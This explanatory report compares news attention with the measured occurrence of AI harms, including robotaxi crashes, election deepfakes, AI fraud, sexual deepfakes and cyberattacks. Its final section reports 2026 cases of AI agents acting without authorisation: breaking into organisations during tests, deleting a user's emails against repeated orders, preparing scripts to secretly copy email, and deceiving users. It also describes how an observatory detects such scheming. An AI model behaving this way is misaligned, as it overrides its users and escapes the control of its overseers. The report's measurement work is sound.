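**change in attention per event = growth in coverage ÷ growth in events**

Suppose that stories about a harm increase from 100 to 300 from one year to the next, while recorded events increase from 20 to 40. Coverage tripled and events doubled, so attention per event grew by a factor of 1.5. That factor is the same even if the record contains only a tenth of all events, as long as the share is a tenth in both years.

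If the record became more complete over the period, the number of events appears to have grown faster than it did, and the result is too low. The comparison also shows only the direction of change. A harm can get more attention per event every year and still get less than its share of attention overall.

### Choices that change the answer

The ratio depends on which harms are included, because its numerator and denominator are both shares of a total. The invented example below first compares two harms, then adds a third, very common one.

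| | Stories | Events | Ratio, two harms | Ratio, three harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | 60 | 100 | 6 | 50 |
| Deepfake scams | 40 | 900 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| False medical notes | 20 | 9,000 | – | 0.2 |

Changing the other harms in the set moved deepfake scams from less than half their share of attention to almost four times their share, though nothing about the scams themselves had changed. Someone can therefore make it look as if the press exaggerates a harm by comparing it with something common and dull. Robotaxi crashes get 13.5 times as many stories per event as deepfake scams whichever other harms are in the set, so "A gets 13 times as much coverage per case as B" is a more robust claim than "A gets too much coverage".

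Weighting by severity can shrink or even remove a gap. Suppose an average robotaxi crash is nine times as bad as an average deepfake scam. The 100 crashes in the two-harm comparison would then count as much as the 900 scams, and the ratio for crashes would fall from 6 to 1.2. Data can help in choosing weights, but someone still has to decide how many emptied bank accounts are as bad as a broken leg. It is best to publish the unweighted ratio as well, so that readers who disagree with the weights can see how much the weighting changes the result.

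Coverage and events also need to refer to the same period. This is difficult because databases often add events late, and news coverage can also lag, since a lawsuit can produce more stories than the injury that led to it. When a harm is growing quickly, a lag in coverage makes it look neglected. If events increase by 90% a year and coverage arrives six months late, dividing this year's stories by this year's events makes attention per event look 27% lower than it is.

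Uncertainty about occurrence usually matters more than all of this. If a harm gets 20% of the coverage and its share of occurrences could be anything from 2% to 40%, the ratio of coverage to occurrence ranges from 0.5 to 10, and nobody knows whether the harm gets too much attention or too little. A forecaster should calculate the ratio at both ends of the plausible range and call a harm over-covered only if both ratios are above 1.

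### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, both attention and occurrence have usable figures. In the OECD study, their share of AIM's incidents fell from nearly 18% in 2022 to under 8% in 2025, but the number of entries about them rose from about 17 a month (18% of 92) to at most 26 (8% of 324). The share fell because journalists reported on far more incidents of other kinds, so it does not show that attention to self-driving cars declined.

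The number of crashes comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if an airbag deployed, someone went to hospital or property damage reached a set threshold. Mengesha and colleagues compared these reports with an estimate of the miles driven.

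| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crash reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crash reports nearly doubled, but miles more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%.

#### How solid is the fall in the crash rate?

The mileage for 2025 is the least reliable number. An industry association had estimated total miles only up to May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues started from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, which imply that its cars had driven a total of about 170 million miles by December. They then had to guess Waymo's share of all self-driving miles. The association's figures suggested 49%, while Waymo accounted for 68% of crash reports, and they averaged the two.

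A share of crash reports is a poor estimate of a share of miles, because using it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often as everyone else's. But with either 49% or 68%, the industry's rate of crash reports fell in 2025 from 9.4 per million miles in 2024. With 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025, and the rate was 4.4. With 68%, it drove about 137 million miles, and the rate was 7.5. The rate would have stayed the same or risen only if the industry drove about 108 million miles or less in 2025.

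Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the crash counts were probably within 10% of the truth and the mileage within a factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, they gave a 91% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per mile did not, compared with 58.6% in their chatbot study. The weight was higher mostly because they had a real count of crashes.

The count may also include some crashes twice. NHTSA warns that two companies may report the same crash and that it can't always match the reports. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then streamlined the reporting requirements partway through the later year, on 16 June. If fewer crashes had to be reported after that date, part of the fall in the crash rate is an artefact of the new rules.

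#### Did attention keep up with crashes?

AIM's entries cover 2022 to 2025, but the crash reports in the table start in 2024, so the growth in entries shouldn't be divided by the growth in crash reports. An older NHTSA count, from a presentation on crash types, solves part of this problem. It gives 148 crashes in 2022, 495 in 2024 and 434 in 2025. The 2024 figure is close to the 537 above, but the 2025 figure is less than half of 1,021, possibly because it doesn't cover the whole year.

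AIM's entries about self-driving cars grew at most 1.6-fold between 2022 and 2025. Crashes grew 2.9-fold if there were 434 in 2025, and 6.9-fold if there were 1,021. Attention per crash therefore fell to about half its 2022 level on the lower count and to less than a quarter on the higher one. The exact figures are doubtful because AIM covers the whole world and includes harms other than crashes, while NHTSA counts only US crashes. But mismatched sources alone can't easily explain a difference this large.

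The decline doesn't necessarily mean that journalists are neglecting the subject, because most of the reported crashes caused property damage and no injury. In one group of 287 crashes that NHTSA classified, 191 involved another vehicle or object backing into the self-driving car. A newspaper that covered such a crash in 2022, when robotaxis were a novelty, would have little reason to cover hundreds more like it. If most of the additional crashes were minor, attention per serious crash may have fallen much less, or not at all. Checking this would require repeating the comparison with only the crashes that caused injuries.

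The crash rate also can't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Operators of self-driving cars have to report many minor collisions of a kind that human drivers often don't report, so comparing 5.4 crashes per million miles with police figures for human drivers would make self-driving cars look worse than they are. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of roads and count only crashes that are recorded whoever is driving, such as those in which an airbag deploys. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full account should subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles. By that measure, robotaxis could prevent more crashes than they have, even in a year when they have a record number.

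## For which AI harms does attention exceed occurrence, and for which does it fall short?

Crash counts for self-driving cars can be compared with news coverage, but records are weaker for four other much-discussed harms: election deepfakes, fraud with cloned voices and faces, sexual deepfakes, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms. In 2024, predictions about election deepfakes went well beyond the known cases. Attention to fraud and sexual deepfakes seems to fall short of their occurrence, because most victims never appear in any public record. For the cyberattacks, the evidence doesn't show whether attention exceeds occurrence or falls short of it.

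### Election deepfakes

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* collects some of their predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk the world faced. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that six weeks before the US presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information.

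Alarm about the use of AI to deceive voters reached a record in 2024. The magazine WIRED listed 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed them all in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and found no intent to deceive in 39. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to avoid government retribution, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 known attempts to deceive voters with AI.

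The list is certainly incomplete. Another list, by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. Both lists depend on somebody noticing a fake and publicising it, so their similar totals don't show that either is close to complete.

Comparing AI fakes with fakes made without AI is more useful, because fact-checkers probably miss some of both. The News Literacy Project, a US non-profit, found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each deceptive AI fake would have cost to make without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

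In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, and the call did a lot to shape how people remember the year. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a man made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A Harvard lecturer told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of two major false stories in the weeks before the November election, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's hurricane relief.

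#### What a count of fakes leaves out

Brookings objects that, with so little data, calling 2024 a non-event is as hasty as predicting a catastrophe was. This is a fair objection to any conclusion about the effect of deepfakes. A list of known fakes leaves out those that circulated only in private chat groups and those that nobody recognized as fake. It also gives every video the same weight, regardless of how many views it had.

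Some of the harm may come from false denials. Once voters know that AI can imitate anyone, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the technology's real dangers. A count of deepfakes would miss it because the recording is real. Deepfakes may also harden opinions without changing anyone's vote. Another researcher told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

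However, a fall in public trust would not prove that deepfakes caused it. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which some people see deepfakes, others see only warnings about them, and a third group sees neither.

In 2024, attention fairly clearly exceeded the number of known deceptive fakes, but it is much less clear that attention exceeded their effect on trust.

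#### The 2026 midterms

The 2024 result is a poor guide to the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, because convincing fakes have become easier to make. In April, the American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described a flood of them, but that description does not measure how many there were. Any count made after the vote will need careful interpretation.

State laws on political deepfakes could increase the number of recorded cases without any increase in deception. According to The American Prospect, most of these laws only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, and labelled adverts are easy to find. The count could also fall if social media platforms look less hard for fakes than they did in 2024, when they made election-safety commitments. An elections specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told the magazine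 that platforms should renew those commitments.

A fair comparison with 2024 would count only deceptive uses of AI, along with cheap fakes. Until someone makes that comparison, a forecaster has no good reason to assume either that the midterms will repeat 2024 or that the reported surge in AI fakes is real.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Criminals can use AI to clone a relative's voice, to put a celebrity's face on an advert for a fake investment, or to hold thousands of conversations with potential victims at once. Very little of this reaches an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 entries about deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 21 for 2025. A language model's estimate of how many people lost money in the 2025 cases ranged from 23 to 970,166, which is too wide to be useful.

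The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a much larger record. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the first with a section on AI, counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of these complaints and 71% of the losses. That is about 207 complaints for every matching entry in the AI Incident Database. The table compares the losses in complaints that mentioned AI with all reported losses from the same crimes.

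| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Scam calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a grandchild in trouble may rank third from the bottom among most people's worries. The FBI puts reported losses from such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, less than a hundredth of the losses from investment fraud that mentioned AI.

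#### Why "AI-enabled" is hard to verify

The shares in the table show how often victims mention AI, which may be very different from how often criminals use it. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. A complaint about money lost on a non-existent "AI trading robot" would get the label even if the scammer had never used AI, while a complaint from someone who sent money to a cloned voice and still believes it was a real person would not.

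Losses from investment scams exceeded $8 billion, while complaints that mentioned AI covered only $632 million. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the figures don't demonstrate it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

It is difficult to check whether an individual scam used AI, because few victims record their phone calls and a message written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a person. The scammers' own computers might provide better evidence. In 2025 the FBI took part in 13 joint operations with Indian police against fraudulent call centres, which led to about 175 arrests. If police recorded which of the raided centres had AI tools and what the staff used them for, the resulting sample wouldn't depend on what victims noticed.

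Even that would not show how much of the loss AI caused, since many of the scams would have worked without it. Reported losses from investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the FBI had no AI figures for the earlier years, so there is no AI trend to compare it with.

Later reports tend to repeat the number without these doubts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reported that victims had lost nearly $893 million to "AI-enabled fraud". The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, then put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for cryptocurrency losses is also about seven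 times the reported amount. The multiplier can correct for victims who didn't file complaints, but not for complaints that mention AI when the scammer didn't use it.

#### How large is the gap?

The 4.8% complaint rate cited by the Federal Trade Commission implies about 21 victims for every complaint. Applying that multiplier to all 22,364 complaints gives roughly 466,000 victims. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the other multiplier, which scales up losses rather than victims. If people who lose the most are the most likely to complain, the records will contain a larger share of the losses than of the victims. But neither multiplier comes from data on AI fraud.

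The direction of the gap is easier to establish than its size. In 2025, a single FBI complaints centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 640 times the 35 known attempts to deceive voters in 2024. To get the same attention per case, AI fraud would have needed about 640 times as much news coverage as those attempts, which seems very unlikely.

One election fake isn't equivalent to one scam complaint. A faked political video can reach millions of people, while a complaint usually concerns one victim, and a single scam operation can produce many complaints. If each operation produced 100 complaints (an invented figure), there would be about 224 operations, still more than six times the number of election fakes. Someone could still defend the way attention was divided if they think one deceptive election video does as much harm as hundreds of emptied bank accounts.

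Most respondents to the British survey said they had encountered AI fraud, so the public may be more aware of it than the number of news cases suggests. The shortfall in attention is clearest in news-based records of individual cases, the records a forecaster is most likely to use.

It is also unclear whether people are getting better at resisting these scams. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, but they declined to classify the trend because nobody counts the attempts. Security companies publish large percentage increases, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025. Without the number of attempts in 2024, readers can't tell how many more there were in 2025, since a rise from 1 to 14 is also 1,300%.

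### Sexual deepfakes

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts the case as one of its 1,331 incidents, although the students targeted more than one girl.

Sexualised images aren't obviously neglected compared with other AI harms to children. The study classes them as harms to a child's dignity and social identity, one of the areas where its reported incidents are concentrated. But there are probably far fewer recorded incidents than victims. If one in a thousand teenagers in a country with 10 million of them had been the subject of such an image, that country alone would have 10,000 victims. The study's 1,331 incidents cover every kind of AI harm to children worldwide.

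#### Why a common harm produces few reports

A girl may never learn that the image exists. If she does, she may tell nobody, or only a teacher, and the school has good reasons to keep the matter quiet. A local newspaper that hears of it has to protect the children's identities. Editors may also be less interested in the fifth such school than in the first, and may instead commission a general article about the problem, which a database might count once or leave out.

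This can severely distort a count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students at 400 schools make such images in one year, with ten victims at each school, and that 5% of these schools get into the news. A database would gain 20 incidents for 4,000 victims. If the number of schools doubled the next year but only 2.5% got into the news because the novelty had worn off, the database would again gain 20 incidents, even though the number of victims had doubled.

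General articles can keep sexual deepfakes prominent even when news outlets report few individual cases. Attention could then look high if measured by the number of articles, but close to zero if measured by the number of victims whose cases were reported.

#### Complaints, hotlines and surveys

In 2025, 214 complaints to the FBI about crimes against children mentioned AI. The category covers all kinds of sexual abuse and exploitation of minors, so some of these complaints may not have involved deepfakes. AI was also mentioned in 1,764 complaints about extortion. Some of those may have involved threats to publish faked sexual images, but the FBI doesn't say how many. Neither number is a good guide to how common the harm is, because a teenager is more likely to tell a parent or teacher than to file a complaint on a federal website for internet crime.

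Specialist hotlines should see more of these cases. IC3 referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US hotline, though these covered all kinds of online crime. But hotline figures usually count reports or files, not children. One child can appear in hundreds of images, several people can report the same image, and an image of a child who doesn't exist has no individual victim. A hotline's numbers can also jump when a large platform improves its scanning, even if people aren't making more images.

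For this harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend data from platforms as well as population surveys. Data from the companies that run the apps would also help, since the girls in Almendralejo never used the app that produced the images and a survey of its users would miss them.

The wording of a survey can greatly change how common a harm appears. In a school of 1,000 pupils where everyone has heard about the one victim, 100% would say they know of a case, but only 0.1% have been the subject of an image. A newspaper could report the first figure as if nearly every child were affected. It is better to ask whether respondents have been victims in the past year, although this misses those who don't know about the images and those who won't say.

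Individual cases therefore almost certainly get much less attention than their frequency would suggest, but the available evidence is not enough to estimate how many there are. Multiplying the 214 complaints or the database entries by a fixed factor would not work, because so many of the victims had no reason to contact the FBI or a journalist.

### AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate a trend in these attacks, partly because of Verizon's conflicting breach figures. The table shows those figures alongside the matching database entries for the two years they compared.

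| | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 1 | 2 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 3 | 4 |
| Breaches in the financial sector | 927 | 1,300 |
| … at firms known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| … at firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| Breaches in all sectors | 12,195 | more than 22,000 |

The database entries are too few to show a trend. Each database has one more match in the second year than in the first, so a single news story could account for the difference. Mengesha and colleagues' software does not report a trend when either period has fewer than three matches, so it would report none for the AI Incident Database here.

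The breach figures are larger but just as hard to interpret. Breaches in the financial sector rose by 40%, but breaches in Verizon's data as a whole rose by at least 80%, so the financial sector's share fell from 7.6% to under 6%. Because the set of contributors changes, the 40% rise could reflect more attacks on financial firms or simply more data.

The number of breaches at large firms is even less certain. It fell from 117 to 50 if none of the firms of unknown size were large, but rose from 765 to 942 if all of them were. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between, and the data don't show whether breaches rose or fell.

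#### How many of the attacks involved AI?

Verizon's breach figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and Mengesha and colleagues found no source that does. This gap matters more than all the other problems. If attackers used AI in half of the financial sector's breaches in both years, AI-enabled breaches rose by 40%, from about 464 to 650. If AI's share grew from 10% to 50%, they rose sevenfold, from about 93 to 650. These percentages are invented, and the breach data give no reason to prefer either set.

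Mengesha and colleagues deal with this by assuming that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI. They count any use of AI to support an attack, including help with writing an email. The assumption is plausible under that definition, but "AI-enabled cyberattack" then means little more than "cyberattack", so a rise in the number would mean only that there were more attacks.

The best data on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic, which gave Verizon information on 793 people or groups it had caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Half of them had sought the model's help with about 15 or more hacking techniques, and the most active with 40 to 50. Some attackers therefore rely heavily on AI, but we can't estimate from this sample what share of all attackers do, because it included only those who used AI. Verizon concluded that AI mostly helps attackers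 automate well-known techniques and use them at a larger scale.

The exposure is just as hard to estimate. Perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 financial organisations worldwide have the 1,000 employees needed to count as large, but nobody knows how often attackers try to break into them.

News coverage can't be used to estimate how often attackers use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with very little human involvement. A case like that attracts attention because it is new, whereas an ordinary breach in which a criminal used a chatbot to improve an email may never be linked to AI. Coverage could therefore be excessive for the first kind of attack and inadequate for the second, and no available figure shows whether AI-assisted attacks get too much or too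 little coverage overall.

Banks usually have to report serious breaches to regulators, so governments may already hold better data. Adding a question to those reports about whether investigators found evidence of AI use, and what the AI was used for, would help more than additional news coverage.

### The four harms compared

The confidence ratings below apply to the direction of the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain for all four harms.

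| Harm | Attention | Best evidence of occurrence | Direction of the gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Over half of Americans very concerned; predictions of catastrophe | 35 known attempts to deceive voters worldwide; cheap fakes seven times as common in the US | Attention exceeded known cases | Moderate for the number of fakes, low for their effect on trust |
| Election deepfakes, 2026 | Reports of a flood before the US midterms | No count comparable with 2024 before the vote | Unknown | None |
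| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | 21 database entries on investment scams in 2025 | 22,364 FBI complaints that mention AI; few victims complain | Attention to cases falls short | High that records miss most victims, low for how many involved AI |
| Sexual deepfakes of minors | Some prominent school cases and many general articles | 214 FBI complaints about crimes against children that mention AI, a poor guide to the total | Attention to cases falls short | Moderate |
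| AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms | One to four database entries a year | Sector breaches up from 927 to 1,300, with AI's share unknown | Unknown | None |

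## Did AI agents act without authorisation more often in 2026, or were such cases only reported more?

In 2026, AI systems carried out a few cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In July, during a security test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other companies then disclosed similar cases, and a British monitoring project reported a record number of agents disobeying or deceiving ordinary users.

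Reports of AI agents acting without authorisation clearly increased in 2026. It is harder to tell how much the behaviour itself increased, because more people were using agents and more were looking for misbehaviour.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the year's total so far at more than 1,600. The only exact figures come from Daily News, a news-summary site, whose *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*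 (2026) gives 306 incidents for July, a rise of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

The project described in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discards clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger model scores the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the project counts posts that score at least 5 as incidents.

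Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search found about 3.4 million posts. The first model kept 183,420 of them, the second gave 895 a score of 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 had a score of exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

The project looks for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, but it also counts related behaviour, such as open disobedience. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Eastern Eye describes another, in which an agent removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations panel uses "loss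 of control" for more serious situations, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Most of the Observatory's cases would not meet that definition.

In a check on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human reviewers' joint scores slightly more closely than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the posts partly to include examples of each behaviour, so the check doesn't show how often the model accepts an ordinary post by mistake. The model accepts fewer than one in 200 posts, so even a small error rate could add many false cases.

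The table compares the first and last 32 days of the study.

| | 12 Oct – 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb – 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

July's doubling followed a fall of about half since March, so it only brought the count back to slightly above its earlier peak. The Centre told Hindustan Times that there were 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. June's 158 incidents come to 5.3 a day. Over 30 days, the two peaks amount to roughly 339 and 315 incidents. If incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

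### When the test cases happened and when they became public

The Observatory leaves out experiments, so its total should not include the best-known cases of 2026, most of which happened while companies were training or testing their models. The table gives the dates of the main cases, mostly from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Case | Date of event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
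|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July | 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Review of more than 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
| Meta model breaks into a company | Not given | Not given | 5 August |
| Google model breaks into three companies | May | Not given | 18 September |
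| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not given | 23–24 September |
| Agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | By Transluce, an outside research lab | 28 September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September, by Anthropic | 9 October |

The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents.

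Six of the seven cases became public after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, but at least five of those six had begun before it. None of the cases was public at the end of June, but by the end of October four were known to have begun between April and June. Counting by disclosure date puts two cases in July, one in August, three in September and one in October. This makes September look like the worst month, although none of the three cases disclosed in September happened then.

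The July announcement led to other disclosures in different ways. Anthropic found its cases by searching old test records. Google confirmed its own only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, and the Australian prime minister revealed the Medicare case after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Where the discovery date is unknown, a four-month delay could mean that a company failed to notice the event or that it noticed and kept quiet. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) write that developers found cases after July that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, which leaves both possibilities open.

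Recent months will also appear to have had fewer cases than they did. The Medicare case took about 14 weeks to become public and the false police tip took 12. If such delays are typical, many cases from September would not have come out until December.

The seven cases are also not fully independent. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into companies. It said Meta's case involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A single faulty test environment can cause incidents with several developers' models, even if those models don't overstep more often in general.

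### OpenAI starts disclosing harmless cases

OpenAI changed its disclosure policy on 16 September. Reuters (2026) reported that the company would publish cases of unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, including isolated cases that harmed nobody. The policy covers every stage from development to public use. Anyone can count these published cases, unlike those in the confidential reports that some new laws require.

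OpenAI published six cases that day, none with significant consequences. Two were from May. In one of them, while answering a question, a model put its own document online and then cited it as a source. Under the OECD's definitions, cases like this would be hazards at most.

The policy could increase OpenAI's count of reported cases without any change in its models. As an invented example, if its agents did something unauthorised 20 times a month and one of those actions caused harm, the company would publish one case a month if it disclosed only harmful ones, but could publish 20 under the new policy.

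The policy is wide enough to include actions that an agent prepared but didn't carry out. In a later disclosure on 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though according to Hindustan Times, it never ran the scripts or sent an email. The case is informative about the model, but OpenAI's monthly totals from September 2026 onwards are best treated as a new series.

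### Ten runs out of 122

Tests avoid some of these problems because the people running them know how many chances an agent had to misbehave. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. This interval is calculated as if the runs were independent, so it is too narrow if many runs repeated the same few tasks.

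The rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* notes that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some prompts were also misconfigured, according to Scientific American. The institute wanted to measure the most the systems could do, while most people use agents for tasks like fixing a web page, with the filters on.

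The conditions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since in some runs they went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. The agents did not break out of the institute's secure test environment. The institute found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Anthropic's review found three incidents in just over 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. The institute's rate is almost 4,000 times as high, but Anthropic was reporting break-ins at real organisations, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action online. The runs also differed in their tasks and internet access. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September, so its July count was not final. Neither rate is a sound basis for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

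The institute's result doesn't show a trend either. Hindustan Times attributes 17 of 19 recorded actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparing the two models would also require knowing how many runs each one had. To find out whether agents were acting without authorisation more often, the institute would have to run the same test on older models.

### More use, more capable agents or more looking?

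The simplest explanation for a real rise in incidents is that people used agents more. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, came out in November 2025, after the Observatory's data begin. If the use of agents by people who post on X grew about fivefold by March, that growth could explain the whole increase. The Observatory has no measure of use, so it cannot check this.

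But use alone can't easily explain why the Observatory's daily count fell by half between March and June and then doubled, since people probably didn't halve their use of agents over those months. Companies may have fixed some faults and introduced others with new models, or users may have lost interest in posting about misbehaviour and later regained it.

More capable agents could also overstep more often, because an agent that can find several ways to finish a task may try one that its user has forbidden. The research organisation Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. This makes the attack less surprising, but it doesn't show that models have become more likely to overstep, because a model could get better at both hacking and obeying instructions.

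On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raised the question of whether the leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold. Such a threshold could explain similar incidents at several companies within a few months, but so could a shared testing contractor and a sudden search through old records.

Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory rated a growing proportion of its cases as more severe because of the deception or misalignment involved. This is some evidence that the agents themselves changed. However, the project's 0-to-9 score partly measures the quality of the evidence, so if the severity rating depends on that score, longer and clearer screenshots would also raise the rating.

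Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to separate real growth in incidents from growth in discussion by comparing incidents with related posts. Incidents grew 4.9-fold and related posts 1.7-fold, so incidents per related post nearly tripled. The increase is therefore unlikely to have come only from more people complaining about AI, but a change in how they complained could still have contributed. If users learned that complaints with screenshots get more attention, more of their posts would pass the test for evidence even if agents behaved exactly as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting, wider use and changes in the models could all have played a part.

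The number of cases in ordinary use therefore probably rose between October 2025 and March 2026, if only because many more people were using agents. There is no good evidence on whether agents overstepped more often per hour of use. Many of the disclosures of companies' test cases from late July to October resulted from increased searching, since most of the events were months old. This doesn't show that such events were equally common in 2025, because nobody has done a comparable search of that year's records.

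### Does coverage exaggerate the problem, or does monitoring miss most of it?

Most of the cases did little damage. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and the Australian government said nobody had accessed personal information. The attempts on the Canadian site apparently failed, and the false murder tip was marked as spam before it reached the police. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harms in their data were minor or easy to reverse. They say poor understanding of instructions, rather than deliberate scheming, might explain the worse ones, such as deleted databases. A reader who knows only that there were 300 "loss of control incidents" in a month would probably imagine much more serious harm.

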